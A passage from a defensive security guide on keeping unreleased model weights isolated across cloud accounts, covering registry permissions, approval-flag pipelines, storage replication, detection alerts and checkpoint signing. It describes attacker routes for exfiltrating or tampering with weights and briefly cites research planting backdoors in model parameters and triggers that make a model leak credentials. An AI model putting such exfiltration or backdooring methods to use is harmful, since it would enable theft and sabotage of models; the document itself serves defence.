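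The instructions include no step for removing the permission after the copy, but removing it is easier than in SageMaker. The copied model belongs to the destination project and has its own encryption settings, so it keeps running without the permission. In a Google forum thread, *Vertex AI model registry*, one user trying to work across two projects reported granting much broader access by giving a service account the Owner role, which allows almost anything in a project.

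If a copy request doesn't specify a model version, Google copies the one labeled "default", so anyone who can move that label to another version can choose which weights the next such request copies. The copy doesn't include existing evaluation results, so staff in the destination project can't tell from the new entry whether the model passed its tests.

Azure's registry stores the models itself. Microsoft describes it as a central place outside any team's workspace, from which workspaces across the organization can deploy models, including workspaces in other subscriptions. A training team can publish a model there without giving anyone access to its own storage. The registry then works like a transit account, except that models stay in it after they are deployed. Administrators control access through roles, according to Microsoft's introduction to registries. A serving workspace that can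 use the registry's models can access the weights of every model the team has published there. Separate registries for candidates and releases would keep serving workspaces from accessing unreleased models.

To compare the designs, suppose a developer registers 20 of its 200 checkpoints and approves 12 of those. If the developer follows the providers' examples and never narrows or removes a permission, an intruder in serving could read the following:

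| Arrangement | Checkpoints in reach |
|---|---|
| SageMaker, AWS's deployment sample applied to the training bucket | 200, of which 180 only by guessing names |
| SageMaker, central hub | 20 |
| SageMaker, hybrid, with serving deploying from the hub | 12 |
| Vertex AI, permission to export models from the training project | 20 |
| Azure, one registry for all candidates | 20 |
| Azure, separate registry for approved models | 12 |

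The Vertex AI figure is based on the narrow permission, and the default role may grant wider access. In SageMaker, a bucket rule limited to the current version's folder would reduce any of the figures to one.

### The approval flag as a control

A SageMaker model version normally starts as pending, and someone then approves or rejects it. What happens next depends on the developer's deployment setup. AWS says some of its project templates deploy approved versions to production automatically. In the September 2026 designs, approval produces an event that triggers a rule, which starts a deployment pipeline. The older AWS design deploys to a test account first. The developer can then require another manual approval or let the pipeline continue to production.

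Permission to set the flag can therefore amount to permission to deploy, and developers may grant it without realizing this. AWS's deployment sample lets the deploying account update versions, the operation that approves them. An intruder in the serving account could approve any checkpoint in the model group and wait for the developer's own pipeline to deliver it. AWS's guidance for governing models across several accounts gives development accounts the same permission on a shared group, so the people who train a model may be able to approve it.

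A reasonable explanation for the permission is that a pipeline often has to update the entry to record that a version has reached testing or production. SageMaker stores this lifecycle stage separately from the approval status. The first part of the September 2026 post includes a sample rule that relies on this separation to stop researchers from moving a model to the production stage.

But the deployment rule in the second part responds to approval status, not to stage. If a researcher's request changes only the approval status, it contains no stage, so the sample rule does not block it. If the researcher otherwise has permission to update versions, the pipeline will start. A developer who combines the two parts needs a second rule for approval status.

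The training account can also bypass the officer when it creates an entry, because the request includes an approval status. AWS's sample sends "pending", but the accompanying policy doesn't stop the training account from sending "approved". A pipeline that acts on any approved version might then deploy a model the officer has never seen. AWS also suggests using a tag to lock a model group after approval, as HKU SPACE AI Hub describes. The tag prevents changes to the entries but not to the files they point to, so the bucket needs its own lock.

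Letting evaluation set the flag is risky because evaluation machines run untrusted code, though developers may want to do it because the tests run there and the scores are available immediately. An intruder who can approve versions from evaluation could have the pipeline deploy a checkpoint without refusal training to customers. An intruder could also approve an unreleased model so that the pipeline copies its weights into the serving account, where a second break-in is enough to steal them.

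Removing the evaluation account's permission to set the approval flag doesn't help if a program approves every version with a high enough score, because whoever writes the score then decides. A human officer is also exposed to this problem, though less so, because the metrics that MLflow copies into an entry come from the researcher's own run, and an intruder in the training account could falsify them. The officer needs at least some results from tests that the training account can't alter. A signed approval would make the decision harder to forge, and the deployment identity should be able to refuse a version that lacks one.

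Manual approval is impractical for intermediate checkpoints, which may go to evaluation several times a day. Those transfers can run automatically if their pipeline cannot deploy to serving. An officer then needs to approve only releases, which are rare enough to review carefully.

### When the platform's own identity can read other models

A managed platform needs its own identities to fetch and run customers' models. If those identities have broad access, a deployed model may reach weights that no customer shared with it.

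In 2024, researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, altered a model and deployed it in their own test project on Vertex AI. Their paper *ModeLeak* reports that the model ran under a Google-managed identity that could read the weights and images of every other model deployed in the project. These included adapters, the additional weights produced by fine-tuning a large language model. Google's console did not let users export the tuned language models, but the identity could read the storage that held the adapters. A separate flaw let anyone with permission to run custom training jobs use another Google-managed identity, which had access to all of the project's storage buckets.

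Google fixed both flaws that The Hacker News (2024) covered in November of that year, but later researchers kept finding platform identities with too much access. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) showed in *Double Agent* that default settings in two other parts of Vertex AI let users with few rights take on the roles of service agents. Google responded that the services were working as intended, according to Cyber Security News.

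Unit 42's *Double Agents* found that the default identity behind a deployed AI agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. In response, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses such identities, and it advised customers to replace the default with an identity of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Customers have to make this change themselves, so a developer who never reads the advice keeps the default.

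In June 2026, *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), another Unit 42 study, reported the finding closest to the one from 2024. It examined the software that uploads models to the Vertex AI registry. If a user didn't choose a bucket, the software derived a bucket name from the project's name and region without checking who owned the bucket. An outsider could therefore receive the upload and replace the files in the short interval before Google's service read them. The registry entry looked normal, and the user had no sign that the weights had changed.

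Once the replaced model ran, it could use an identity with the same name as the one in the 2024 research. In Hadad's tests, that identity could again read the weights of other deployed models, so either the 2024 fixes left part of the access in place or it returned later. Google changed the upload software twice, making the bucket names unpredictable on March 31, 2026, and adding an ownership check on April 15. These changes block this method of attack, but Hadad reports no change to what the identity can read once an attacker gains access.

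After the 2024 findings, Unit 42 advised customers to separate test environments from production and to let very few people deploy models into a project that holds sensitive ones. In both the 2024 and the June 2026 research, the exposed weights belonged to models deployed alongside the compromised one. A developer who has to run an unreleased model on a managed platform is therefore better off giving it its own project, even if the registry permissions on a shared project look correct.

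## Replication rules that copy checkpoints automatically

A serving account that keeps its own copy of each release needs no permission on the training bucket, and the storage service can deliver that copy. Once a developer writes a replication rule, the service copies every matching new object to another bucket without anyone starting a job. Replication pushes the objects out of the training bucket, so the serving account gains no access to the training account. However, the channel between the accounts stays open, because the rule keeps copying new objects between promotions.

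### How replication works in Amazon S3

Amazon's storage service, S3, can copy files between buckets in different accounts, and AWS's *Replicating objects within and across Regions* suggests this for production and test accounts that use the same data. Both buckets must first have versioning turned on, which keeps the old version of a file when someone overwrites or deletes it. If an administrator later turns versioning off at the destination, replication fails, according to AWS's *Requirements and considerations for replication*.

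The developer then creates a role in the training account for S3 to use. The sample role in AWS's *Setting up permissions for live replication* can list the training bucket, read every object in it, and write copies and delete markers to the destination bucket. An administrator in the serving account adds a policy to the destination bucket that grants this role access.

AWS's sample bucket policy also lets the role turn versioning on and off in the serving bucket. The role can't do this at first because its own policy in the training account doesn't include that permission. But a training administrator could add it without asking anyone in serving, and turning versioning off would weaken serving's protection against overwritten files. The serving administrator can safely leave the permission out of the bucket policy, since AWS doesn't list it among the role's minimum permissions.

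The rule belongs to the training bucket and names the role, the destination and a filter. The filter selects objects by prefix (the beginning of their names), by tags (short labels attached to them), or by both. AWS's *Replication configuration file elements* explains that an empty filter covers the whole bucket. The rule takes effect as soon as someone saves it, according to AWS's *Configuring replication for buckets in different accounts*, so there is no time for a second person to check it between saving and activation.

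By default, S3 doesn't replicate checkpoints encrypted with a key from AWS's key management service. To copy them, the developer has to opt in and let the replication role decrypt with the source key and encrypt with the destination key. The sample policies in AWS's *Replicating encrypted objects (SSE-S3, SSE-KMS, DSSE-KMS, SSE-C)* limit the role to objects with one prefix, and the simplest sample applies the same limit to the keys. The limit on the keys stops working if the developer turns on S3 Bucket Keys, an option that reduces requests to the key service, and the key permission must then name the whole bucket. Encrypting unreleased checkpoints with a separate key avoids this problem, because a role that can't use that key can't copy them, whatever the replication rule's filter selects.

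As with other pushes, the training account can end up owning the copies in the serving account's bucket. AWS's *Changing the replica owner* describes an option that makes the destination account the owner instead.

S3 replication doesn't carry most deletions from the training account to the serving account. If someone deletes a specific version in training, the copy in serving stays. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* describes this as protection against malicious deletion. Under the current rule format, an ordinary delete, which only hides the file behind a marker, doesn't replicate by default either. An intruder in training therefore can't erase the served model by deleting the original, but a developer also can't recall a checkpoint that way.

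Replication can also be slow. AWS expects it to take 24 to 48 hours but doesn't guarantee this, and warns that a large object can take several hours. A paid option promises to copy nearly everything (99.9 or 99.99 percent, depending on the AWS page) within 15 minutes. According to AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control*, the guarantee doesn't apply while the transfer rate is above the default quota of 1 gigabit per second. At that rate a 2 TB checkpoint takes almost four and a half hours, and delivering it in 15 minutes would require about 18 gigabits per second. A developer can ask for a higher quota. Since S3 copies each file separately, serving machines need a way to detect when a checkpoint is complete.

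These delays matter little for a planned monthly release. They make replication a poor way to fetch an old version during a rollback.

### Approved checkpoints that never arrive

An S3 replication rule copies only objects stored after the rule is created, according to AWS's *Setting up live replication overview*. If a developer tests a checkpoint and then writes a rule to send it to serving, S3 will not copy that checkpoint. The mistake is easy to miss because the rule looks correct and produces no error.

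Tagging a checkpoint as "approved" after it has been stored won't make S3 copy it. A replication rule can select objects by tag, but AWS says the uploader has to attach the tag in the same request that stores the object. In Omori's *I tried to see if tag contents are replicated when tagging objects*, a support engineer stored a file, created a rule, and then tagged the file. S3 copied neither the file nor the tag. The file was also older than the rule, so the test can't show whether that or the late tag prevented the copy.

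Tags are unsuitable for recording approval because a tag triggers a copy only if it is attached when the checkpoint is uploaded, before anyone has tested it. The training job attaches this tag, and an intruder in the training account could attach it too.

After approval, a release job can copy the checkpoint into a folder that the replication rule covers. The copy is a new object, so S3 replicates it. Anyone who can write to that folder can release a checkpoint, so the developer should give write access only to the release job.

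AWS offers Batch Replication to copy older objects on request, as its *Replicating existing objects with Batch Replication* describes. This can supply the missing checkpoint, but it can also send a bucket's entire history to serving if the person running it selects too much.

### When someone widens the filter

An intruder in the serving account can't use replication to request another checkpoint, because nothing in that account determines what S3 copies. But S3 copies every object that matches the replication filter without review, so the filter must always be correct.

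In the earlier example, a training bucket holds 200 checkpoints of 2 TB each. The current release is in a folder called "release/", and the rule's filter limits copying to that folder. A new training run saves a checkpoint every four hours. An engineer can't work out why an approved checkpoint hasn't arrived, so they clear the filter. The checkpoint still doesn't arrive because it is older than the rule, but S3 now copies every new checkpoint from the run, six a day. A few weeks later, the engineer discovers Batch Replication and runs it on the whole bucket.

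| State of the rule | Unreleased checkpoints copied to serving |
|---|---|
| Filter limited to "release/" | 0 |
| Filter cleared, after one day | 6 |
| Filter cleared, after 30 days | 180 |
| The same, plus Batch Replication of the older files | 379 |

The 180 new checkpoints take up 360 TB if they contain only weights. If the run also saves its optimizer state to the same bucket, the total is about 2.5 PB, and someone may notice the high storage bill before they notice the replication rule.

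Clearing the filter exposes fewer old checkpoints than a read grant on the whole bucket, which would have exposed all 199 at once. But it is harder to undo, because restoring the filter leaves all 180 copies in serving's bucket, where an intruder can read them without making any requests to the training account. Revoking a read grant, by contrast, cuts off an intruder who hasn't yet copied anything.

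Someone in serving then has to delete the copies, but Object Lock, which some developers use to protect production weights, can prevent that. It stops anyone from deleting a file for a fixed period. If the serving bucket locks new files by default and the originals have no lock, S3 applies the serving bucket's lock to the copies. In the strictest mode, not even an administrator can remove an unreleased checkpoint before the period ends. A short lock in the bucket where copies arrive, and a longer one in the production bucket, would limit how long unwanted copies have to stay.

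Omitting the trailing slash from a replication filter's prefix can make it match more than intended, as it can in a bucket policy. The prefix "release" also matches "release-candidates/", so the rule would copy candidates that later fail their tests too.

If the replication rule's filter is cleared, the role's permissions determine which objects S3 can copy. AWS's basic sample policy lets the role read the whole training bucket. The narrower policy in its encryption samples would let the role read only objects under "release/", so S3 couldn't copy the rest.

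### Who decides where the weights go

Anyone who can change the rule's filter and destination controls which checkpoints S3 copies and where it sends them. *Abusing the Replicator* (Traxler, 2022), by a researcher at the security company Vectra, showed that this person needs no permission on the objects themselves, because S3 reads them with the role's permissions. A member of the training staff who can't open any checkpoints could therefore have S3 copy every new one to a bucket of their choice.

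The destination can even be an outsider's bucket. The serving administrator's bucket policy can't prevent this, because it controls only what enters serving's bucket, and a thief can write a policy that admits the replication role to their own. The role's own policy can stop the transfer if it names each bucket the role may read from and write to. Traxler's example of a dangerous role has an asterisk in place of the permitted buckets, so it can write to any bucket whose owner allows it.

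That remedy fails if the person who can change the replication rule can also edit the role. AWS's sample policy for people who create replication rules lets them attach and rewrite policies on roles in a particular folder whose names start with "s3". This is convenient for someone setting up replication by themselves, but it also lets them remove the role's limits and then change the rule. A developer should give these two permissions to different people, or at least deny both to anyone whose daily work is training models.

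### Two-way replication

Some services run from two regions so that one can take over if the other fails. For this, AWS recommends two-way replication, with one rule copying from bucket A to bucket B and another copying from B to A. Each rule can cover a whole bucket, so that a change made in either bucket appears in the other.

If A is the training bucket and B is the serving bucket, the return rule lets serving write into training. An intruder in serving needs no permission on the training bucket. Once they overwrite a checkpoint in the serving bucket, S3 uses the return rule's role to copy the altered file back to the training bucket, where it becomes the current version. The developer can recover the earlier version because versioning preserves it, but a training or evaluation job that loads the checkpoint by name gets the altered one. This violates Biba's rule against writing up, though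 the developer may have approved the return rule to protect against outages.

The return path can also carry changes to tags and access control lists. By default, S3 sends these changes only from the original to the copy. The replica modification sync option also sends them back, according to AWS's *Replicating metadata changes with replica modification sync*. If this option is on and a pipeline reads approvals from tags, an intruder in the serving account could edit the copy's tags to change the approval on the training account's original.

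Two-way replication is reasonable between two production buckets in different regions, since both contain the same released models. An intruder in one region could still overwrite the weights served in the other, so a developer more worried about tampering than outages can use one-way rules from a single production bucket. Neither arrangement should include the training bucket.

### Google Cloud, Azure and a one-time copy

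Google's Storage Transfer Service uses transfer jobs, which can run once, on a schedule, or whenever a new object appears. A Google-managed identity reads the source and writes to the destination, so anyone who can edit a job can use that identity's permissions, much as with the S3 role. Unlike S3 replication, a scheduled job also copies existing objects that match a newly widened filter, because each run compares the two buckets and copies what is missing. In the example, the next run would deliver the 199 old checkpoints too.

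In Azure, an administrator sets up object replication with matching policies on the source and destination storage accounts. By default, a rule copies only new objects, but the administrator can include existing ones. While a policy is active, Azure blocks all other writes to the destination container (its equivalent of a bucket), so an intruder in the inference account can't alter the copies there but can still delete them.

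The providers also differ in how they treat transfers to another company. For storage accounts created since mid-December 2023, Azure blocks replication to or from another tenant (the directory that a company's subscriptions share) until an administrator allows it. This makes it harder to send weights to an outsider, but a developer's training and serving subscriptions are usually in the same tenant, so the default doesn't stop a widened filter from copying checkpoints between them. S3 will copy to an outside account if the role's policy and the destination bucket's policy both allow it. On Google Cloud, a developer can block transfers to outside buckets by drawing a service perimeter around the training project, but shouldn't rely on a default to do so.

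All of these services can be compared with a job that copies the files of one named checkpoint and then stops:

| Method | What crosses if someone widens the filter | Stops without further action |
|---|---|---|
| S3 replication | New checkpoints | No |
| Google, scheduled job | 199 old checkpoints, then new ones | Only if the job has an end date |
| Google, job triggered by new objects | New checkpoints | Only if the job has an end date |
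| Azure object replication | New checkpoints, and old ones if the rule includes them | No |
| One-time copy | Nothing, because there is no filter | Yes |

A one-time copy is better than replication for promoting a checkpoint from training to serving. A mistake in the name affects only one checkpoint, and the permission can expire the same day. Replication saves very little work for a developer with twelve releases a year, although saving work is the usual argument for it.

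Replication is more useful after a checkpoint has been released, for copying it from one production bucket to serving buckets in many regions. Everything in the production bucket is already released, so even a rule with an empty filter exposes nothing new. S3 doesn't automatically replicate an object that itself arrived by replication. But if the release reaches the serving account in a quarantine bucket, and a checking role makes a fresh copy in the production bucket, the regional rules will replicate that copy.

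### Detecting a changed rule

S3 acts on a new replication rule immediately, so a developer wants to know about changes within minutes. Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, publishes a ready-made alert for this in *AWS S3 Bucket Replicated to Another Account*. The alert searches CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, for successful PutBucketReplication events, which AWS records whenever someone creates or changes a bucket's replication settings. The search runs every five minutes and covers the previous six minutes.

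The alert is described as finding rules whose destination is in a different account from the source, but its search only looks for the text "Account=" in the recorded request. According to AWS's *Destination*, the account number is an optional field that a developer fills in when transferring ownership of the copies. The alert might therefore miss a rule that sends checkpoints to another account without that field. A developer should test this before relying on the alert.

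Splunk's *AWS Exfiltration via Bucket Replication*, a similar alert from another monitoring company, checks every PutBucketReplication event, with or without an account number, and produces more false alarms. It does nothing until the customer switches it on. It is also slower, because it runs hourly and excludes the latest ten minutes, so a change could go unreported for up to 70 minutes. If a checkpoint is saved every four hours, the chance that a new one appears in that time is about 29 percent, compared with about 2 percent in five minutes.

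Elastic lists backups, disaster recovery, central log storage and migrations between accounts as legitimate causes of its alert, and suggests exceptions for known roles or planned maintenance periods to reduce noise. These exceptions are a problem for checkpoints because someone can widen an approved rule by changing only its filter, while the approved role and destination stay the same. An exception for the role hides this change completely. Even without one, an analyst who checks that the destination belongs to the company will probably close the alert.

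The event contains the complete new settings rather than a list of changes, so the developer needs a stored copy of the approved rule and a program that compares the new settings with it, including the filter. The program can then ignore harmless events and still detect a change to the role.

Records of the copying itself are less reliable. Traxler found that if a company logs object activity only for selected buckets, which many do to save money, the source account's log shows S3 reading each file but not where the copy went. AWS replied that this was expected behavior and, as of August 2022, had declined to change it. If the copies go outside the company, the entry for the rule change may be the only one in the developer's own logs that identifies the destination.

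Inside the company, a scheduled job in the serving account can provide a second check by listing the checkpoints in the arrival bucket and raising an alarm if one isn't on the list of approved releases. It would detect a widened replication filter even if nobody noticed the rule change, but only after the first unreleased checkpoint had reached the serving account.

### Preventing the change

The most effective control is a separate release bucket that holds only approved checkpoints and is the only bucket with replication rules. Clearing a rule's filter would then copy no unreleased checkpoints, because the bucket contains none. To copy unreleased checkpoints, someone would have to create a new rule on the training bucket, which looks much more suspicious than an edit to an existing one. The replication role should be able to read only the release bucket, so that such a rule would fail.

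A fixed list of destinations protects against copying checkpoints to outsiders. Elastic recommends enforcing it with service control policies, which are limits that a company sets from its central management account and that administrators in the training account can't lift. Such a policy can block every role in the training account from replicating to a bucket that isn't on the list. The central team must then update the policy to add a region, but that happens rarely enough to be acceptable.

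The same kind of policy can stop training staff from changing replication settings or the replication role. The developer can reserve those changes for a small release team whose members can't put checkpoints in the release bucket. Sending an unreleased model to an outsider would then take at least two people, or an intruder with both sets of credentials. The people who run the management account can still override these restrictions.

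A developer can also disable the rule between promotions. The release team then has to enable it before placing the checkpoint in the release bucket, because the rule doesn't copy files added while it was off. But each change logs another PutBucketReplication event, and analysts who see two routine ones a month are more likely to overlook an unexpected third. With a separate release bucket, leaving the rule on exposes so little that it's probably better to do that and keep the routine events out of the logs.

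## Signing checkpoints and verifying them before loading

Narrow permissions limit which checkpoints can reach the serving account, but they don't show that the files in the arrival bucket are the ones the developer tested. An intruder in the training account or a transit account may have changed them. Digital signatures let the receiver detect such changes. The signer uses a private key to compute a short value from the checkpoint's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

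A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format for signing models, in June 2025. OMS works with models of any size and format, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

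### The format from the inside out

The innermost part of an OMS signature is a set of digests. The signing program computes one for each file *f* in the checkpoint, usually with an algorithm called SHA-256, and then computes an overall digest *R* from the others:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*f*ᵢ)

*R* = SHA-256(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂ ‖ … ‖ *h*ₙ)

The symbol ‖ means "followed by". Changing any bit in a 2 TB checkpoint changes the digest of the file containing that bit, and therefore *R*, so the 32 bytes of *R* are enough to identify the whole checkpoint.

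A statement lists each file's path and digest in in-toto, an open format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. A bundle wraps the envelope and adds what a receiver needs to check the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that this is a public key or a chain of certificates if the developer manages its own keys. For a checkpoint of 400 files, the bundle would be roughly 100 kilobytes or less.

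Signing one list is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an intruder could combine the weights of one checkpoint with the vocabulary file of another, and every signature would still be valid. A single signed archive would also prevent this, but a machine that needs only some of the files would have to check all of them.

### Verifying in order

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends OMS and says that a receiver should decide whether it trusts the signer before it checks the files. hsiangjenli, in *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, lists the steps that the standard software then takes. Together they give this sequence for a serving account:

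1. Read the bundle and compare the signer with a list of permitted signers that the serving account already has.
2. Check the signature on the statement.
3. Recompute the digest of every file and compare it with the statement. Reject the checkpoint if any file differs, is missing or isn't listed.
4. Recompute the overall digest, confirm that it matches the statement, and look it up among the versions approved for serving.
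5. Load the checkpoint.

Skipping the first step makes the others useless. An intruder who replaces the weights can sign the replacement with their own key and put the matching public key in the bundle, and the signature will be valid. The receiver must therefore obtain the permitted key separately from the bundle. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's certificate from the same catalogue service that provides its models. Someone who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A single company can easily avoid this by having an administrator install the key in the serving account once, in advance.

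Unlisted files are a smaller gap. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting the settings file from a signed model was enough to make verification fail. But users can tell the software to skip certain paths. IBM tells users of its signed Granite models to skip two items that Git adds to the download. Skipping those is harmless, but a serving job with a long list of exceptions could accept an extra program file in the checkpoint folder without checking it.

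Verification should also happen close to loading. CoSAI recommends checking a model right after download and, ideally, again just before it goes from disk into memory. A check in the quarantine bucket can't detect a change made later in the production bucket. Even on a single machine, if software checks a file on disk and then reads it a second time to load it, someone could swap the file in the short interval between. Computing the digest from the bytes already in memory prevents this.

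### How long it takes

Checking the signature takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all the verification time goes into computing the digests. A single stream at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes to hash a 2 TB checkpoint. Using 32 parallel streams cuts this to about half a minute, but only if the storage can deliver 64 gigabytes per second.

Published measurements are sparse. Sigstore, an open-source signing project whose software OMS builds on, timed an early version once on several models, the largest of which was 14 GB. The last column scales those results up to 2 TB:

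| Machine and method | Time to verify 14 GB | Same speed at 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, parallel | 1.8 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 48 virtual processors, not parallel | 11.8 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors, either method | About 2 minutes | Almost 5 hours |

The fastest result may be better than a serving machine would achieve. The larger machine had 200 GB of memory, so it could have kept the model there after signing it, whereas a serving machine has to fetch the files first. Seven streams can keep up with a 100-gigabit connection, which delivers 12.5 gigabytes per second. If the machine computes digests as the files arrive, the check adds very little to the almost three minutes the transfer takes.

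Large models usually run on several machines that each hold part of the weights. Because OMS lists files separately, each machine can verify only the files it loads. With 16 machines, each one checks 125 GB, which takes about a minute even in a single stream. Verification therefore takes too little time to justify skipping it when a machine restarts.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the bytes haven't changed since someone signed them with a particular key. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, that anyone approved it, that it is the current version, or that nobody else has a copy.

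If an intruder in the training account alters the weights before the signing job runs, the job signs the altered version and every later check succeeds. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* gives examples of how small such a change can be. In one experiment, researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. In another, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to make an Alibaba model reveal a project's credentials in response to a certain trigger. A signature check would expose either change only if the weights had been signed before it was made.

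CoSAI wants developers to sign models as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, which protects customers but can't detect earlier tampering. CoSAI suggests using both signatures. Early signing is practical even for full training checkpoints. At the speed of Sigstore's fastest test, signing 14 TB takes half an hour. A run that saves every four hours can fit this between saves and split the work among many machines.

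Approval needs its own signature. If the training job signs all 200 checkpoints in the earlier example as it saves them, a serving account that checks only for that signature would load any of them, including the 199 that nobody has promoted. The developer should have a different identity sign a second statement that the checkpoint with overall digest *R* may run in a named environment. CoSAI's paper allows for such claims about a model's properties alongside claims about its integrity, and says that the receiver should check them against its own deployment policy.

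### Replaying an old checkpoint

Signatures and approvals remain valid after the developer stops using a model. An intruder in a transit account can exploit this by replacing a new release with last year's version, which security engineers call a replay. The old version passes the checks because its digests match, its signer is on the list and someone did approve its files. Customers then get a model with weaknesses that the developer has since fixed, and the intruder may know those weaknesses well.

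The remedy is a short signed record of which version is current. It contains a serial number *n*, the overall digest *R* of the checkpoint and an expiry time *t*. The serving account accepts a record only if its signature is valid and

*n* ≥ *n*ₗₐₛₜ and now < *t*

where *n*ₗₐₛₜ is the highest serial number the account has accepted so far. The first condition stops an intruder from sending an old record along with the old checkpoint. The second stops them from simply withholding new records. If records last seven days, an intruder can hold serving on an outdated version for a week at most.

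Expiry means the developer has to renew the record every week, even if it releases a model only once a month. If a renewal is late, it is probably best to leave machines that are already running in service and raise an alarm, since otherwise a fault in the signing system would cause an outage. The account also has to store *n*ₗₐₛₜ outside the serving machines, because a newly started machine has no history of earlier records.

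Rollback is a legitimate return to an old version, so the record must allow it. The developer can issue a record with a higher serial number and the old digest, but the signer must then be available whenever a rollback is needed, including at night. Listing both the current and previous digests in each record lets operators switch between them without a new signature, but an intruder could then also force a return to the previous version. If that version has a serious flaw, the developer can issue a new record that omits its digest.

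### Signing again after conversion

Developers often convert a checkpoint before serving it. They may round the weights from 16 bits to 4, or divide the files differently for the serving machines. This changes the weight files, so the signature from training no longer matches, even if the conversion worked as intended.

CoSAI says that whoever converts a model must sign the converted version. But a signature that covers only the output shows that the conversion job produced the files, not which model it converted. An intruder could give the job an unapproved checkpoint and get back a correctly signed model. The job must therefore also sign a record of which checkpoint it converted.

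SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording how someone built a piece of software, already has fields for this. In SLSA's format, "subject" identifies the output and "resolvedDependencies" lists what went into it. Applied to a 2 TB checkpoint that a developer compresses to 0.5 TB, the process works like this:

1. The conversion job verifies the original's signatures before reading the weights.
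2. It converts the weights and computes digests of the new files.
3. It signs a statement containing the overall digests of the input and the output, the version of the conversion software and the settings.
4. The serving account verifies the new files against this statement. It then checks that the input digest belongs to a checkpoint with valid training signatures.

For the last step, the serving account needs only the original's small signature files, not its weights. If the conversion happens before promotion, the 16-bit version can stay on the training side, and a quarter as much data crosses the boundary. In its 2025 paper, CoSAI described signed records of this kind as a future feature of the OMS software, so a developer may need a separate tool to produce them.

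The conversion job is an attractive place to tamper with a model because its output is expected to differ from its input. Repeating the conversion on a second machine, under a different administrator, and comparing the digests would reveal tampering. This works for simple rounding, which gives the same result each time. Some compression methods use sample data and calculations whose last digits vary between runs, so their outputs may differ even without tampering.

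Developers should also test the converted version. In a joint October 2026 paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its task performance. An approval based on the 16-bit version doesn't cover that risk, so the approval and the record of the current version should both contain the digest of the files that will run.

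### Accepting files from an untrusted relay

A receiver that verifies signatures doesn't have to trust the route the files took. CoSAI makes this point about public model hubs, which can't alter a signed model without the customer noticing. The same applies to a transit account, a replication rule or a disk that someone carries between buildings.

Signing helps with isolation because the serving account can verify where a checkpoint came from without reading the training bucket, querying the training account's registry or logging in to any of its services. It needs the files, the bundle, the permitted signer's public key and the current-version record, all of which except the key can arrive through the relay. Signing also removes one advantage of pulling files directly from the training bucket, since doing so no longer gives better assurance than collecting them elsewhere.

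Signatures protect only against alteration. An intruder in the relay can still copy, delete or delay the weights, so the transit bucket also needs encryption, narrow permissions and prompt cleanup.

### Where the signing key should live

The signing key has to stay out of the training account. A separate signing account can hold it, preferably in a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. The OMS software supports such devices through the standard PKCS#11 interface, according to Maruseac and colleagues. The serving account should hold only public keys, so that a break-in there doesn't let anyone sign models for other environments.

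If a training role can ask the signing account to sign any digest, an intruder with that role can get valid signatures without the key. So besides holding the key, the signing account needs its own conditions for signing a release, such as approval by two people.

The signing account can work from the list of digests, so it never needs permission to read the weights. But it then relies on whoever computed the list. To reduce that reliance, the evaluation account can compute digests of the copy it tested, and the signing account can sign only if they match the training account's. An intruder who wants to substitute a different model after testing would then have to control both the training and evaluation accounts. If the intruder altered the model before testing, both lists would match, and only the tests could reveal the change.

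In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can follow when a signing key leaks, but stronger protection for the key wouldn't have stopped the intruders. The attack better illustrates the danger of signing software that has already been tampered with.

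Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A key stolen afterwards is useless, but an intruder who controls the job can still request a new certificate. Sigstore also allows a more precise list of permitted signers. On Google Cloud, the identity in the certificate includes the machine account's name and its project, so a serving account can accept "release-signer" in one particular project and reject every other job there.

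### What a public log would reveal

To expose misuse, Sigstore normally records each signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list whose entries are never removed. If an insider secretly signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, but only if someone looks for it. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identities.

The log reveals little about a model that a company is about to publish, but it can reveal a lot about an unreleased one. The certificate contains the signer's identity, so a project named "next-model-training" would disclose that a new model is in training. The timestamps show when and how often the developer signs. If a training job signs a checkpoint every four hours for 90 days, it leaves 540 entries, and a competitor can see roughly when the run began, whether it paused and when it ended. The developer can't delete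 these entries. A thief could also use a logged signature to prove to a buyer that stolen weights are genuine.

OMS supports private Sigstore installations and a company's own certificates, so developers can keep internal signatures off the public log. A private log protects against insiders only if the people who can sign models can't alter it, so it belongs in the separate logging account or with an outside auditor who sees digests but not project names. The developer can sign the model again publicly on the day of release.

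### Checkpoint files that run code

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long saved checkpoints in pickle, the format Python programs traditionally use to save data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind of instruction tells the loader to call a function chosen by the file's author. Loading an intruder's pickle file can therefore run the intruder's code with all the permissions of the job that loads it.

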